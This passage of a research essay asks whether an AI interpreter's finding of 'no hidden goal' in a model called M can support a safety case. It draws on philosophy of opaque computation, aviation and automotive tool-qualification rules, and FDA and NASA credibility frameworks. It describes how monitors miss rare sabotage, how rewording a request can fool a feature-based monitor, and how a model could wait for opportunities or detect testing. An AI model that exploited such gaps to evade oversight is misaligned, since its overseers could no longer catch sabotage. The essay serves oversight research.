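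Changing the wording slightly can be an informative check. In one example from Ladner and Althoff, a request about cultivating a pathogen activates features related to pathogens. After someone substitutes a synonym, the most active features concern workplace culture, and a monitor that relies on them would let the request through. A developer who tested only the original wording would miss this. The features may not be entirely at fault, since GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next word for 21% of the smallest rewordings.

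Random checks are good at catching common errors but often miss rare ones. If 5% of the interpreter's explanations are wrong and the reviewer tests 60 of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is about 95%, provided the tests always expose a wrong explanation. If only one explanation in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is 6%. A model that attempts sabotage only when it has an excellent opportunity would produce rare errors. The reviewer should therefore also pick some sessions deliberately, starting with those in which M could do the most damage.

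### A minimum evidence package for model M

At a minimum, the company that relies on a clean result for M should give the reviewer five things:

| What the company supplies | What the reviewer does with it | Subclaims it supports |
|---|---|---|
| A fingerprint of the weights, with the saved inputs and activations | Compares the fingerprint with the copy in use and reruns a sample | Access, and currency as far as the weights are concerned |
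| A list of the sessions, layers and tokens that the interpreter examined or skipped | Compares it with the work M will do, especially on the training code for version 4 | Coverage |
| A log of every experiment, kept by the program that ran them | Looks for abandoned hypotheses and unreported results | Coverage, and part of integrity |
| The means to rerun interventions, with the interpreter's predictions recorded first | Chooses the sessions and compares the results with the predictions | Faithfulness |
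| Access to the interpreter for blind tests | Supplies models with and without planted goals, then counts detections and false alarms | Detection |

A formal bound is not on the list because nobody can produce a useful one for a model of M's size. The blind tests are probably the most expensive item, since the reviewer has to train the test models or get them from someone other than the company. They are also the only item that measures how often a clean result is wrong, though only for planted goals.

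The log provides limited evidence of the interpreter's integrity. It would show whether the interpreter had invented a measurement or concealed an alarming one. But if the interpreter deliberately avoided an experiment that would have revealed a problem, its log would look the same as an honest interpreter's.

No item in the package supports the inference subclaim, because each check concerns either particular states in particular sessions or goals that researchers planted in other models. If M's goal becomes a plan only when M opens a file that none of the 5,000 sessions included, M could pass every check and still have the goal.

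## Is it reasonable to rely on a finding when nobody can follow how it was reached?

Even with the full evidence package for model M, a reviewer can't retrace how the interpreter got from lists of numbers to "no sign of a hidden goal". Philosophers have studied this problem since the 1970s, first with a mathematical proof that only a computer could check and later with computer simulations. Many conclude that people may rely on a result without following every step if they have other good grounds for trusting the process. There are some such grounds for trusting an AI interpreter, but they are weaker than those for trusting a well-tested simulation or a microscope.

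### Opaque processes

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who does not know every part of it that affects whether its result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque if human limits mean that the person could never know all of these parts. Both kinds of opacity depend on the person, because a step that one mathematician needs to check may be too trivial to matter to another.

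*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) distinguishes two ways people can fail to know the steps behind a result. They may have no access to the steps, for instance because a computer discards them too fast, or they may have access but be unable to check them all in a reasonable time. The second problem is the serious one for M's interpreter. The company can record every activation and log every experiment, but nobody can work through the interpreter's arithmetic and confirm that it justifies the words the interpreter produced. The interpreter is therefore essentially opaque even to the people who built it.

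Julian Newman has objected that opacity is a symptom of bad software engineering, because people can find and correct errors in a well-structured program. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also hides details from the programmer on purpose. Better engineering wouldn't make a trained network much easier to follow, since nobody designed its weights.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border differ. They showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of 1,834 arrangements of regions, then used a computer to show that it could contain none of them. The calculation took more than a month. They acknowledge that nobody can check the proof without a computer. Some mathematicians disliked its lack of structure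 and elegance, according to *Proofs Versus Experiments*, and others worried about hidden errors in the program.

Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, describe the philosophical debate that followed. In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that the case for the theorem depends on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results, which ordinary proofs do not need. That premise is about a piece of equipment, and people can support it only by testing the equipment. Tymoczko concluded that we know the theorem in the way we know the result of an experiment.

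Tyler Burge replied in 1998 with a comparison to memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma that morning uses it without first testing her memory, and the finished proof contains no premise about memory. Burge had already argued that we may rely on other people's words in a similar way, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* describes his work on computer proofs as extending that view of testimony. On this account, Appel and Haken could accept the computer's output without first establishing that the computer was reliable, but they would have had to give up the belief if they had learned of a malfunction.

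But Burge's argument applies only to a computer whose work people understand in principle. Appel and Haken knew the procedure their computer followed, and could have said at any moment which case it was checking and how. Burge contrasts this with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius has nearly always been right, that track record, rather than the mathematics, gives us good reason to believe the next claim.

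Duede and Davey argue that neural networks are like a genius whose reasoning nobody can follow. They imagine a network that has learned from examples to judge whether four colours are enough for a given graph, and has never made a mistake in testing. Its next answer would deserve a lot of confidence, but only because of its record, since nobody knows what procedure it follows. A transparent proof checker could remove the need to rely on that record, but only if the network supplied a proof.

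An AI interpreter is in the same position as the genius. This doesn't rule out relying on its findings, because a safety case doesn't need mathematical certainty, and engineers also trust brakes on the basis of tests. Peters (2024) similarly argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that scientific conclusions drawn from observations can always turn out wrong, so it may be too demanding to insist on full transparency before trusting an AI. Still, the company can't claim Burge's default trust for its interpreter. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are known to invent details, which is a specific reason for doubt, and the developer has the burden of proof in a safety case anyway.

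### Four grounds for trust

Durán and Formanek developed *computational reliabilism* to explain how people can be justified in believing the results of an opaque simulation. They start from Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Goldman compares this to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, but a lucky cup from a bad machine is no such assurance. In the version for simulations:

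If S believes p because of m, and m is a reliable computer simulation, then S's belief in p is justified.

S doesn't have to know what happens inside m. Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek expect researchers to give reasons for thinking their methods are reliable. They describe four sources of such reasons. They consider the first, verification and validation, much stronger than the last, expert knowledge, but they offer no way to measure the difference.

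*Verification* checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and *validation* checks that the results match the real world closely enough for the intended use. For an interpreter, verification can show that the software recorded the right layer and passed it on intact. It can't go much further, because no equation determines whether a finding such as "M is looking for a place to plant a fault" is correct. Almost everything therefore depends on validation, and the main evidence for it comes from tests with planted behaviours, which interpreters often miss. Researchers must also extrapolate from the accuracy measured in these tests to the conditions of use. For M, this means extrapolating from planted goals to goals that arose by accident, which may be much harder to find.

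*Robustness analysis* tests whether a result survives changes to the structure of the model that produced it. Durán and Formanek give the example of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One followed individual people through a realistic network of contacts, while the other divided the population into areas connected by travel and treated the people within an area as largely alike. The epidemic peaked at nearly the same time in both. In the second, it infected a 5–10% larger share of the population, which the researchers could explain by that model's simpler picture of who meets whom. The agreement on timing is some reason to think that neither model's simplifications produced that result. A company could test its interpreter similarly by training it on another layer or giving it different tools. In the auditing game, the hidden motive appeared in NLA descriptions at one layer but not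 at another, so a clean result from a single setup could be a product of that setup.

A third reason for trust is a *history of successes and failures* with a technique. Durán and Formanek warn that a good record in one field may not carry over to a very different one. NLAs have been public only since May 2026, and each new target model needs its own NLA, so an earlier NLA's record is evidence more about the method than about the new NLA. It is also hard to add to the record. Unlike a weather service, which learns the next day whether it rained, a company whose interpreter misses a hidden goal may not find out for years, and the miss will look like a success until it does.

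The last source is *expert knowledge*. Experts choose a simulation's assumptions and know roughly what its results should look like. In the epidemic study, the researchers expected the mismatch of 5–10%. Durán and Formanek consider expertise weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic, but they accept that it matters more than validation in fields with little data, such as climate science. Data on real hidden goals is also scarce, so safety cases will probably rely on experts. But climate scientists can judge a simulation against well-tested physics, whereas no expert yet knows what a plan for sabotage looks like in a model's activations. Experts could therefore find the interpreter's description plausible even if it is false.

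### Is reliability enough?

One weakness is that the reasons for trusting a process must themselves be trustworthy. Durán and Formanek accept this and admit that they can't say where the chain of reasons ends. In practice it can end with a check that people can do, such as reading a sample of an AI grader's verdicts. But people can't tell from reading an NLA's description whether it is true of the activation.

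Another objection, from Humphreys, is that a process may be right almost all the time and still make rare errors so serious that they should change our view of its reliability. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) sets out to answer this objection and defends the reliabilist position that a high frequency of accurate outputs is a sign of reliability. For a safety case, however, the objection is clearly important. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a dangerous goal. An interpreter that reports "no hidden goal" every time is right about 99.9% of the models but is useless. A developer can meet this objection by reporting separately how often the interpreter catches models with a planted goal and how often it clears harmless ones.

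Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends computational reliabilism from simulations to algorithms more broadly and contrasts it with justification by transparency, which depends on showing how an algorithm's internal mechanisms produce its outputs. Reliabilism was controversial when applied to medicine, and Durán and Jongsma, in *Response to our reviewers*, list its merits as an alternative to transparency among their critics' most prominent concerns. In his slides, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology*, Durán points out that people often obtain transparency by using a second algorithm to explain the first. Anyone who insists on transparency then needs an explanation of the second algorithm too, which leads to a regress. He also quotes Humphreys' conclusion from 2004 that "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science".

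The regress applies to M. The company wants to look inside M because good behaviour in tests isn't enough, but the AI that does the looking is also opaque. A reviewer who accepts that AI's report is trusting it to be reliable and still has no transparent view of M.

### Why people trust microscopes

Biologists trust microscopes, although few know enough optics to satisfy a physicist. The philosopher Hacking argues in *Microscopes*, a 1983 chapter, that this trust depends little on theory. For example, users of the field emission microscope first thought its pictures of molecules were essentially shadows. They went on trusting the pictures after learning that they came from diffraction, a different physical process.

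A better reason for trust is that people can intervene on what they see. A biologist can push a tiny glass needle into part of a cell, inject fluid and watch it come out of the needle. Another reason is agreement between instruments that work on different principles. Electron microscopes showed small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets, and the biologist Richard Skaer expected to prove that the instrument had created them. He put slices of platelets on a metal grid with lettered squares, so that he could find the same spot again, and examined them with a fluorescence microscope too. The dots appeared in the same places. Hacking argues that it would be a preposterous coincidence if two unrelated physical processes had repeatedly produced the same false pattern.

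The grid is itself a test of the microscope. Its makers draw it large, label it with letters and shrink it photographically, so they know what a good microscope should show.

Interpretability has counterparts to all of these. Steering a model with an edited NLA description, as in the rhyming couplet experiment, is an intervention much like the needle. Planted goals correspond to the grid, though they may be easier to detect than natural ones. Agreement between instruments is weaker evidence here than in Skaer's experiment. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and NLAs all read activations, and language models usually put the results into words, so their errors may have a common cause. Inspecting the code that M wrote would be a more independent check.

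Two details of the platelet case matter for clean results. The second microscope showed that the dots were real, but biologists needed chemistry to find out what they were and what they did. The dots also didn't show up under every technique, so a biologist who had used only one of the wrong techniques would have seen no dots and could have concluded that there were none.

Unlike a cell under a microscope, M may also behave differently because it is being studied. Recording activations doesn't change M's computation, so M can't detect the recording, but it may detect that it is being tested. The company may also retrain M until the interpreter finds nothing wrong, which may only hide a problem from the interpreter.

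Hacking thinks the anatomist Xavier Bichat was sensible to ban microscopes from the laboratory in 1800, when they mostly showed distortions they had produced themselves. AI interpreters are already better than those microscopes, since some of their findings hold up when tested by interventions. But microscopists in the 1860s still seriously debated globules that turned out to be artefacts, and users of AI interpreters should expect similar mistakes.

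### Must the decision-maker understand?

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept much of computational reliabilism but argue that it is not enough when a result is supposed to guide action. Any judgment of reliability must then also consider the people involved and the ethical stakes, and whoever acts on the result needs reasons available from their own point of view. Institutions typically have to divide the work of providing those reasons.

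Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues go further in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) and ask decision-makers to show what they understand. They argue that a good safety case is no longer evidence that its writers understood the system, because developers work under time pressure and AI can generate documents that look coherent without anyone understanding them. They propose two additions.

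The first is an *Understanding Basis*, which extends the safety case to explain why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. Its writers check that the argument is coherent, supported by evidence, and consistent with other knowledge. They also list the simplifications that are not literally true and explain why they are true enough. In M's case, one simplification might be the assumption that each feature stands for a single concept.

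The second is a *Personal Understanding Statement*, in which the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make this decision. It covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and the reason for choosing it over the alternatives. The decision-maker should be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict the effects of a change, challenge it and say how it might need revising. Possible tests include defending the case without AI assistance and responding to a plausible AI output that contains a logical flaw.

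The decision-maker doesn't have to understand every part of the case. Barrett and colleagues distinguish *direct grasp*, the ability to reconstruct and defend a part of the case oneself, from *warranted deference*, which means knowing what the part does in the case and having good grounds to trust the understanding of the people who produced it. The statement also records what the decision-maker doesn't grasp and whether the decision depends on it. An executive at M's company doesn't need to know how the software stores activations. But if the clean result is the main support for the decision, the executive must find out how the interpreter reached it, justify deferring, or refuse to decide.

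Barrett and colleagues tried the method in two scenarios. In the first, a team of four spent 12 weeks playing experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots share workspaces with people. RobotCorp wanted to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. The team hoped to build on Google DeepMind's own safety case, but that case assumed Google's internal oversight and, as its reviewers read it, concerned harms above $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. After looking for weaknesses, the team changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in more safeguards and evidence. Writing the personal statements made team members notice gaps in their understanding of a case they had worked on.

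The other scenario was the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book about the danger of superhuman AI. The team only sketched how the method might apply to this question, which is much more uncertain and has far higher stakes.

The trials therefore suggest that people can produce these documents and that doing so can expose problems, but not that the documents lead to better decisions. The team did not compare its decisions with ones made without the method. It had no real evidence to assess for RobotCorp's new safeguards, and it wrote tests of the decision-maker's understanding but never gave them to anyone. It is still unknown whether such tests can distinguish real understanding from a well-prepared performance.

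Barrett and colleagues also leave open what would justify a long chain of deference, in which a chief executive relies on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on safety engineers. An AI interpreter adds a link beyond the engineers, where no person directly understands how the finding was reached. The engineers can then justify relying on the interpreter only by citing tests of its reliability, so requiring understanding doesn't remove the need for those tests. But that requirement could make the executive work out what happens if the interpreter is wrong. For M, that might mean knowing that the review of code changes would be the only remaining protection for version 4.

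## What would the rules for qualifying software tools demand of an AI interpreter?

Engineers who write software for aircraft, cars and trains check it with other software, and their safety standards specify when they may rely on the result. In general, they can use almost any tool if something else checks its output. Otherwise they have to *qualify* the tool, which means gathering evidence that it is dependable enough for that job. If M's company followed these rules, it would need more evidence about its interpreter if the clean result replaced other checks than if it supplemented them. But the rules rest on assumptions about tools that don't hold for a trained network.

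### Why a tool that only checks needs checking

A faulty checking tool can't put an error into a program, as a faulty code generator can, but it can miss one that is already there, and engineers who trust its report may then stop looking. The US aviation regulator's instructions for approving aircraft software (FAA, 2003) required engineers to qualify a tool if its result was the only evidence that the software met some objective, but not if another verification activity confirmed the result. This is why aerospace projects, which test the compiled program anyway, typically don't qualify their compilers, according to *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for aviation software standards.

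The FAA set less demanding requirements for tools that can miss errors but not introduce them, because an error reaches the aircraft only if the development process introduces it and the tool then misses it.

### How aviation sets the level

DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software, and its companion DO-330 explains how to qualify a tool. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts them as one way, though not the only way, to comply with FAA regulations. Its European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, refers developers to the same objectives.

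DO-178C sorts tools by three criteria, which Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, sets out in full:

1. The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error.
2. The tool automates a check and could miss an error, and engineers use its output to justify dropping or reducing some other check or development step.
3. The tool could miss an error, but engineers use its output only for the check it performs.

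The same tool can fall under criterion 2 or criterion 3. A program that analyses source code meets criterion 3 if engineers cite its results only as evidence of the property it checks, and criterion 2 if they also cite them as a reason to skip certain tests.

The tool qualification level (TQL) depends on the criterion and on how serious a failure of the aircraft's software would be. Software at Level A could cause a catastrophe, while software at Level D could cause only a minor failure. TQL-1 is the most demanding:

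| Software level | Criterion 1: can insert an error | Criterion 2: can miss one and replaces other checks | Criterion 3: can only miss one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

DO-330 has 76 objectives at TQL-1 but only 14 at TQL-5, where the user may treat the tool as a black box and needs no evidence about its development. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) lists the user's remaining tasks, which are to write down what the tool must do, check that these requirements are complete and relevant to the intended use, test the tool in the setting where it will run, and consider its known problems. TQL-4 also requires a description of everything the tool does, some detail about its architecture, and verification that the tool matches its description.

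### How the car industry sets the level

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, covers the process around the tool in more detail. The first rating, *tool impact*, is TI1 if the tool can neither introduce an error nor miss one, and TI2 otherwise. The second rating is based on how likely the rest of the process is to reveal a mistake by the tool. It is TD1 for a high likelihood, TD2 for a medium one and TD3 for anything less. TÜV SÜD's *ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools*, a presentation by a certification company, describes TD3 as detection by coincidence.

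Together these give a tool confidence level (TCL), which measures how much confidence users need to have in the tool. A tool rated TI1 or TD1 gets TCL1 and needs no qualification. A TI2 tool gets TCL2 if detection is medium and TCL3 if it is worse. Siemens, which sells engineering software, stresses that the level depends on how engineers use the tool as well as on the tool itself.

Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* applies the scheme to the company's own testing program, Reactis. It assigns TCL1 to false reports of runtime errors and TCL3 to missed errors, probably because engineers investigate a reported error but have nothing prompting them to look for a missed one. Similarly, engineers would investigate an AI interpreter's false alarm, but a clean result would not prompt them to look for a problem it missed.

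For TCL2 and TCL3, ISO 26262 offers four methods of qualification. TÜV SÜD describes what each requires, and M's interpreter would have trouble with most of them:

| Method | What it requires | Could M's interpreter use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence from use | Enough data from the same use in a comparable setting, an unchanged specification and a systematic record of errors | Hardly, because the company may never learn which goals the interpreter missed |
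| Assessment of the development process | An audit against a suitable standard | In part, but a well-run training process doesn't establish what the network learned |
| Validation | Tests against stated requirements, an analysis of errors, and tests under abnormal conditions | Yes, with planted goals |
| Development to a safety standard | Compliance with a relevant part of a standard such as ISO 26262 | Only for the ordinary software around the network |

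How strongly the standard recommends each method depends on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D for the most serious hazards. For ASIL D, the 2011 edition recommends validating the tool and developing it to a safety standard more strongly than the other two methods.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts software tools into three classes: T1 tools produce nothing that could end up in the program, T2 tools can miss errors in it, and T3 tools can introduce them (EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*). M's interpreter would be T2 regardless of what other checks the company kept. For railway software, EN 50128 also counts as evidence built-in functions that prevent or detect a tool's own errors.

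### Classifying the interpreter of model M

Suppose that sabotage of version 4 could be catastrophic, so the company applies the top level in both schemes, Level A and ASIL D. The interpreter doesn't meet criterion 1 as long as it only examines M. It would meet the criterion if the company trained M on the interpreter's reports, because a mistake in a report could then change M.

In the first case, the clean result is the only support, and the company cites it as a reason to accept M's changes to the training code without human review. This use falls under criterion 2, so the interpreter needs TQL-4. Under ISO 26262, the interpreter gets TCL3 because nothing later in the process would reliably reveal a goal it missed.

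In the second case, engineers still review every change. Their review examines the code, not M's goals, so it doesn't confirm the clean result. The company must still qualify the interpreter to count that result as evidence, but only under criterion 3, at TQL-5. Under ISO 26262, the review matters because any sabotage the engineers caught would reveal the interpreter's mistake. If they would catch it 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, a reviewer might call that medium detection and assign TCL2.

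| Use of the interpreter | Aviation | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| The clean result replaces human review | Criterion 2, TQL-4 | TI2, TD3, TCL3 |
| The clean result counts as evidence alongside human review | Criterion 3, TQL-5 | TI2, TD2, TCL2 |
| Alarms prompt investigation, and nobody counts silence as evidence | No qualification | TCL1, no qualification |

At ASIL D, moving from TCL3 to TCL2 would not reduce the qualification required, because the 2011 ratings of the four methods are the same for both. The requirement drops only if the review is good enough for TD1. The interpreter then needs no qualification, but the safety argument depends mostly on the review.

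Both schemes give a company that can't qualify its tool another option. Pothon says that a user without the evidence for TQL-4 may qualify the tool at TQL-5 and claim less for it, which for M means keeping the human review. TÜV SÜD shows a tool moving from TCL3 to TCL1 because the user has made its errors more likely to be caught. Adding a second interpreter would be a poor substitute for human review if neither had been qualified, since Pothon argues that several unqualified tools earn no more credit than one.

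DO-330 also lets a user claim more credit for a tool based on its record. The user qualifies the tool at TQL-5, keeps the other checks running and records what they find. If some of those checks never catch an error, the user can propose dropping them and raising the tool to TQL-4. M's company might use this route to end the code review after a long period in which no sabotage is found. But the record would look the same if M were waiting for a better opportunity, or if the interpreter and the engineers were missing the same faults.

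TQL-4 is the second-lowest of the five levels, which seems lenient for a tool that might be the last protection against a catastrophe. The FAA justifies this level by arguing that two things must go wrong. That argument is reasonable for aircraft software, where a controlled development process already makes errors less likely. Training gives much weaker assurance that M has no hidden goal, so a reviewer who applied the aviation table to M should treat TQL-4 as a minimum.

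### Where the precedent fails

TQL-5 allows a black box, so the interpreter's opacity is less of an obstacle than the difficulty of stating what it must do. Nobody can test the requirement "Report any hidden goal" while researchers disagree about what a goal in a model is. The company could instead set a requirement it can test, such as finding at least 90% of planted tendencies to insert faults into training code, but it would also have to show that this is relevant to a goal M acquired by accident. Present tools would probably fail the test, since the best ones on AuditBench missed about two in five planted behaviours.

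Qualifying an AI interpreter may not require repeatable output. The FAA's 2003 instructions allowed only deterministic tools to qualify, but they didn't require the same input to always give the same output. A tool that doesn't produce the final program could meet the requirement if people could establish the correctness of every output it might give. The FAA later deleted that chapter, so it now serves only as a guide to the reasoning. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) that words its descriptions differently each time could meet this condition if people could check each description. Fixing the wording would make the output repeatable but wouldn't help people tell whether it was true.

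The rules also call for engineers to know how a tool can fail. Under DO-330, robustness tests start from the tool's failure modes and how it should respond to each to avoid producing wrong output. Reactive Systems could list the possible malfunctions for each use of Reactis. An NLA can invent details, with no warning that it has done so, or read an unhelpful layer. Researchers found these failure modes by experiment and can't say how many others there are.

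Finally, qualification under the rules applies to a fixed version of a tool. EL-Sayed notes that IEC 61508 requires users to qualify each new version, and M's company would have to train a new NLA whenever it changed M substantially.

### Can statistics replace some of this?

A supporter of AI interpreters could reply that none of this matters if the interpreter does well in enough tests. Safety engineers already use this kind of reasoning for software with a long record of use. EL-Sayed gives the formula

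confidence = 1 − e^(−t/tₐ)

where t is the time the software has run without a failure and tₐ is the average time between failures that the developer wants to demonstrate. To claim a million hours between failures with 95% confidence, a developer needs about three million hours of failure-free running. This is for the lowest of the standard's safety levels, and the next level needs ten times as much.

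The same arithmetic applies to tests with planted goals. If an interpreter finds the goal in every one of n independent test models, a reviewer can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n. The company would need about 300 test models without a miss to support a miss rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to support one below 0.1%. A perfect score on AuditBench's 56 models would support a miss rate below about 5% if the models were independent, but some share behaviours, so the score would support only a weaker claim.

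Such tests could replace part of what the rules require. They would account for variation in the interpreter's output if the company ran it several times on each model, and they would count a miss even if nobody understood its cause. They would be especially useful when the clean result only has to corroborate other evidence, because a moderate detection rate may then be enough. But the detection rate might not hold for goals that arise by accident, however many planted goals the company used. The company would also need a stated requirement to define what counts as a miss.

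### A proposal for language models as engineering tools

In *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026) adapt the older principles to language models that engineers use as tools. Their work is a proposal from a German research centre, not a rule from a standards body. They rate each use by the model's autonomy, from assisting a person to acting without oversight, and by the harm a wrong output could do. They relate these ratings to controllability and severity in ISO 26262, and combine the ratings into four levels of risk.

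Otten and colleagues put highly autonomous models at the highest level if their outputs directly affect safety-relevant verification results. M's interpreter would be at that level if the company accepted its clean result without checking it. For such models, they ask for comprehensive validation, fallback mechanisms and robust explainability, and say that human oversight must always remain possible. The company could validate its interpreter with planted goals and use the code review as a fallback. Explainability would be harder to provide, because nobody can retrace how the interpreter reached its result.

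## How do regulators judge evidence that comes from a computer model?

Regulators of medical products often receive computer simulation results where they once received only experimental ones. For example, a manufacturer might simulate the stresses in a metal implant and offer the result as evidence that the implant will not break. *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) known as V&V 40, covers such cases. Under this standard, a model needs more credibility the more a decision relies on it and the worse a wrong decision would be.

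In these frameworks, "the model" means the software that produces the evidence. In M's safety case, that software is the interpreter, and M corresponds to the implant.

### From a question to a verdict

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) based its 2023 guidance for medical devices on V&V 40. The FDA's webinar *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024) goes through the guidance's nine steps.

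The manufacturer first states the *question of interest*, which must be about the device or the patient, not the simulation. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. A suitable question for the implant is whether it resists fatigue fracture (cracking from repeated load) under the worst expected radial loading.

The next step is to define the *context of use*, which is the exact role the simulation plays in answering the question, including what other evidence is used with it. For the implant, engineers combine the simulation with physical fatigue tests to estimate the safety margin under the worst load.

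The third step is to assess *model risk*, the possibility that the simulation leads to a wrong decision that harms someone. This risk depends on *model influence*, how much the answer relies on the simulation compared with other evidence, and *decision consequence*, the severity and probability of the harm. The physical tests reduce the simulation's influence on the implant decision, but a fracture inside a patient could cause serious injury, so a reviewer might rate the risk as medium.

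The manufacturer then plans how to show that the simulation is credible enough for that risk. The FDA describes eight kinds of evidence, including checks for software bugs and comparisons with bench experiments, animals or patients. For each kind, the manufacturer picks several factors, divides each into levels of rigour and sets a goal. One factor in a bench experiment is the number of samples, which can range from one to a statistically meaningful number. A medium risk could justify the middle level, a handful of implants.

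Before running any tests, the manufacturer explains why the planned evidence would be enough, and the FDA recommends asking for its feedback at this point. After the tests, the manufacturer judges whether the actual results are enough and writes a report. If the results miss a goal, the manufacturer can still argue that they are enough. There is no formula for deciding this, so it takes clinical and engineering judgement.

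### The FDA's draft on AI

The 2023 guidance covers models built from physical laws or other first principles, and it excludes standalone AI. Yet the FDA's drug centre had received more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. In January 2025 the agency published a draft for such cases, the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which adapts the first three steps from V&V 40. It has seven steps:

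1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any deviations from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

A hypothetical drug shows how the risk rating works. The drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home after the dose instead. The model's influence is high because nothing else would inform that choice, and the consequence of an error is high because a participant could have the reaction at home. The overall risk is therefore high.

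Drug B comes in vials, and an AI system checks from images whether each vial contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from every batch. This lowers the AI's influence, and the FDA rates the risk as medium. The consequence rating doesn't depend on how the company uses the AI, so a second check can lower only the AI's influence.

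The FDA asks for test data that nobody used to develop the model, and for confidence intervals on every performance figure. If people will work with the AI, the company should test them together. The same rule would be useful for M, because engineers may review M's code less carefully after reading a result that shows no problems.

The draft was not final by July 2026. Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* listed it as pending. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the departures of the commissioner and the chief AI officer had raised doubts about how fast the agency's AI plans would move.

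A related document, the FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), did become final in June 2026. Regulators and industry developed it internationally, and it covers machine learning, among other methods. Like the draft, it offers recommendations, not binding rules. It generally rates a model's influence as high if the model is the only support for a decision. If the ratings for influence and consequence differ, the company may base the overall risk on the more important of the two, as long as it justifies doing so.

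### NASA's scores

NASA decided to write a standard for models and simulations after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, according to *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* by Babula, Bertch and colleagues. The current version, NASA-STD-7009B, also starts from risk. Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?* describes a colour scheme that combines the model's influence on a decision with that decision's effect on people, equipment, finances and the mission. A project must apply the standard at the red level and may apply it at the yellow level.

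NASA then has teams score credibility factor by factor. The handbook to the standard, NASA (2026), which now includes guidance on AI models, lists eleven factors:

| Factors about building the model | Factors about using it |
|---|---|
| Origin and handling of the data | Suitability for the proposed use |
| Verification | Origin and handling of the inputs |
| Validation | Uncertainty of the results |
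| Technical review of development | Robustness of the results to small changes |
| Management of development | Technical review of the use |
| | Management of the use |

The scores run from 0 to 4. According to ESRD, which sells simulation software, the recommended way to report them is a spider chart with one spoke for each factor. The standard (NASA, 2024) provides for minimum acceptable levels that depend on how critical the decision is. *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, by Blattnig, Green and colleagues, presented an earlier scale that separated the rigour a decision requires from the rigour a team achieved.

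Separate scores would be useful for M's interpreter, because a single average could hide its weaknesses and make it look moderately credible. The company could score well on the origin of the inputs by saving every activation, and on technical review by bringing in outside experts. It would score badly on validation, and also on robustness if the findings depended on which layer the interpreter read.

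### Taking the interpreter through V&V 40

The company can define its question of interest as whether version 3 of M can edit the training code for version 4 without introducing serious faults. This wording avoids the disputed word "goal".

Here, the context of use is that the interpreter examines the 5,000 coding sessions at stated layers and tokens for signs of intent to introduce faults. If it finds none, the company treats that as evidence that M does not introduce faults on purpose. The company needs other evidence about accidental faults.

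The consequence of a wrong decision is high however the company uses the interpreter, because a fault could affect everything that version 4 later does. The influence varies:

| How the company uses the interpreter | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean result is the only reason for dropping human review | High | High | High |
| A clean result counts alongside human review of every change | Low or medium | High | Medium, or high if the consequence dominates |
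| Engineers investigate alarms, and nobody counts silence as evidence | Very low | High | Medium at most |

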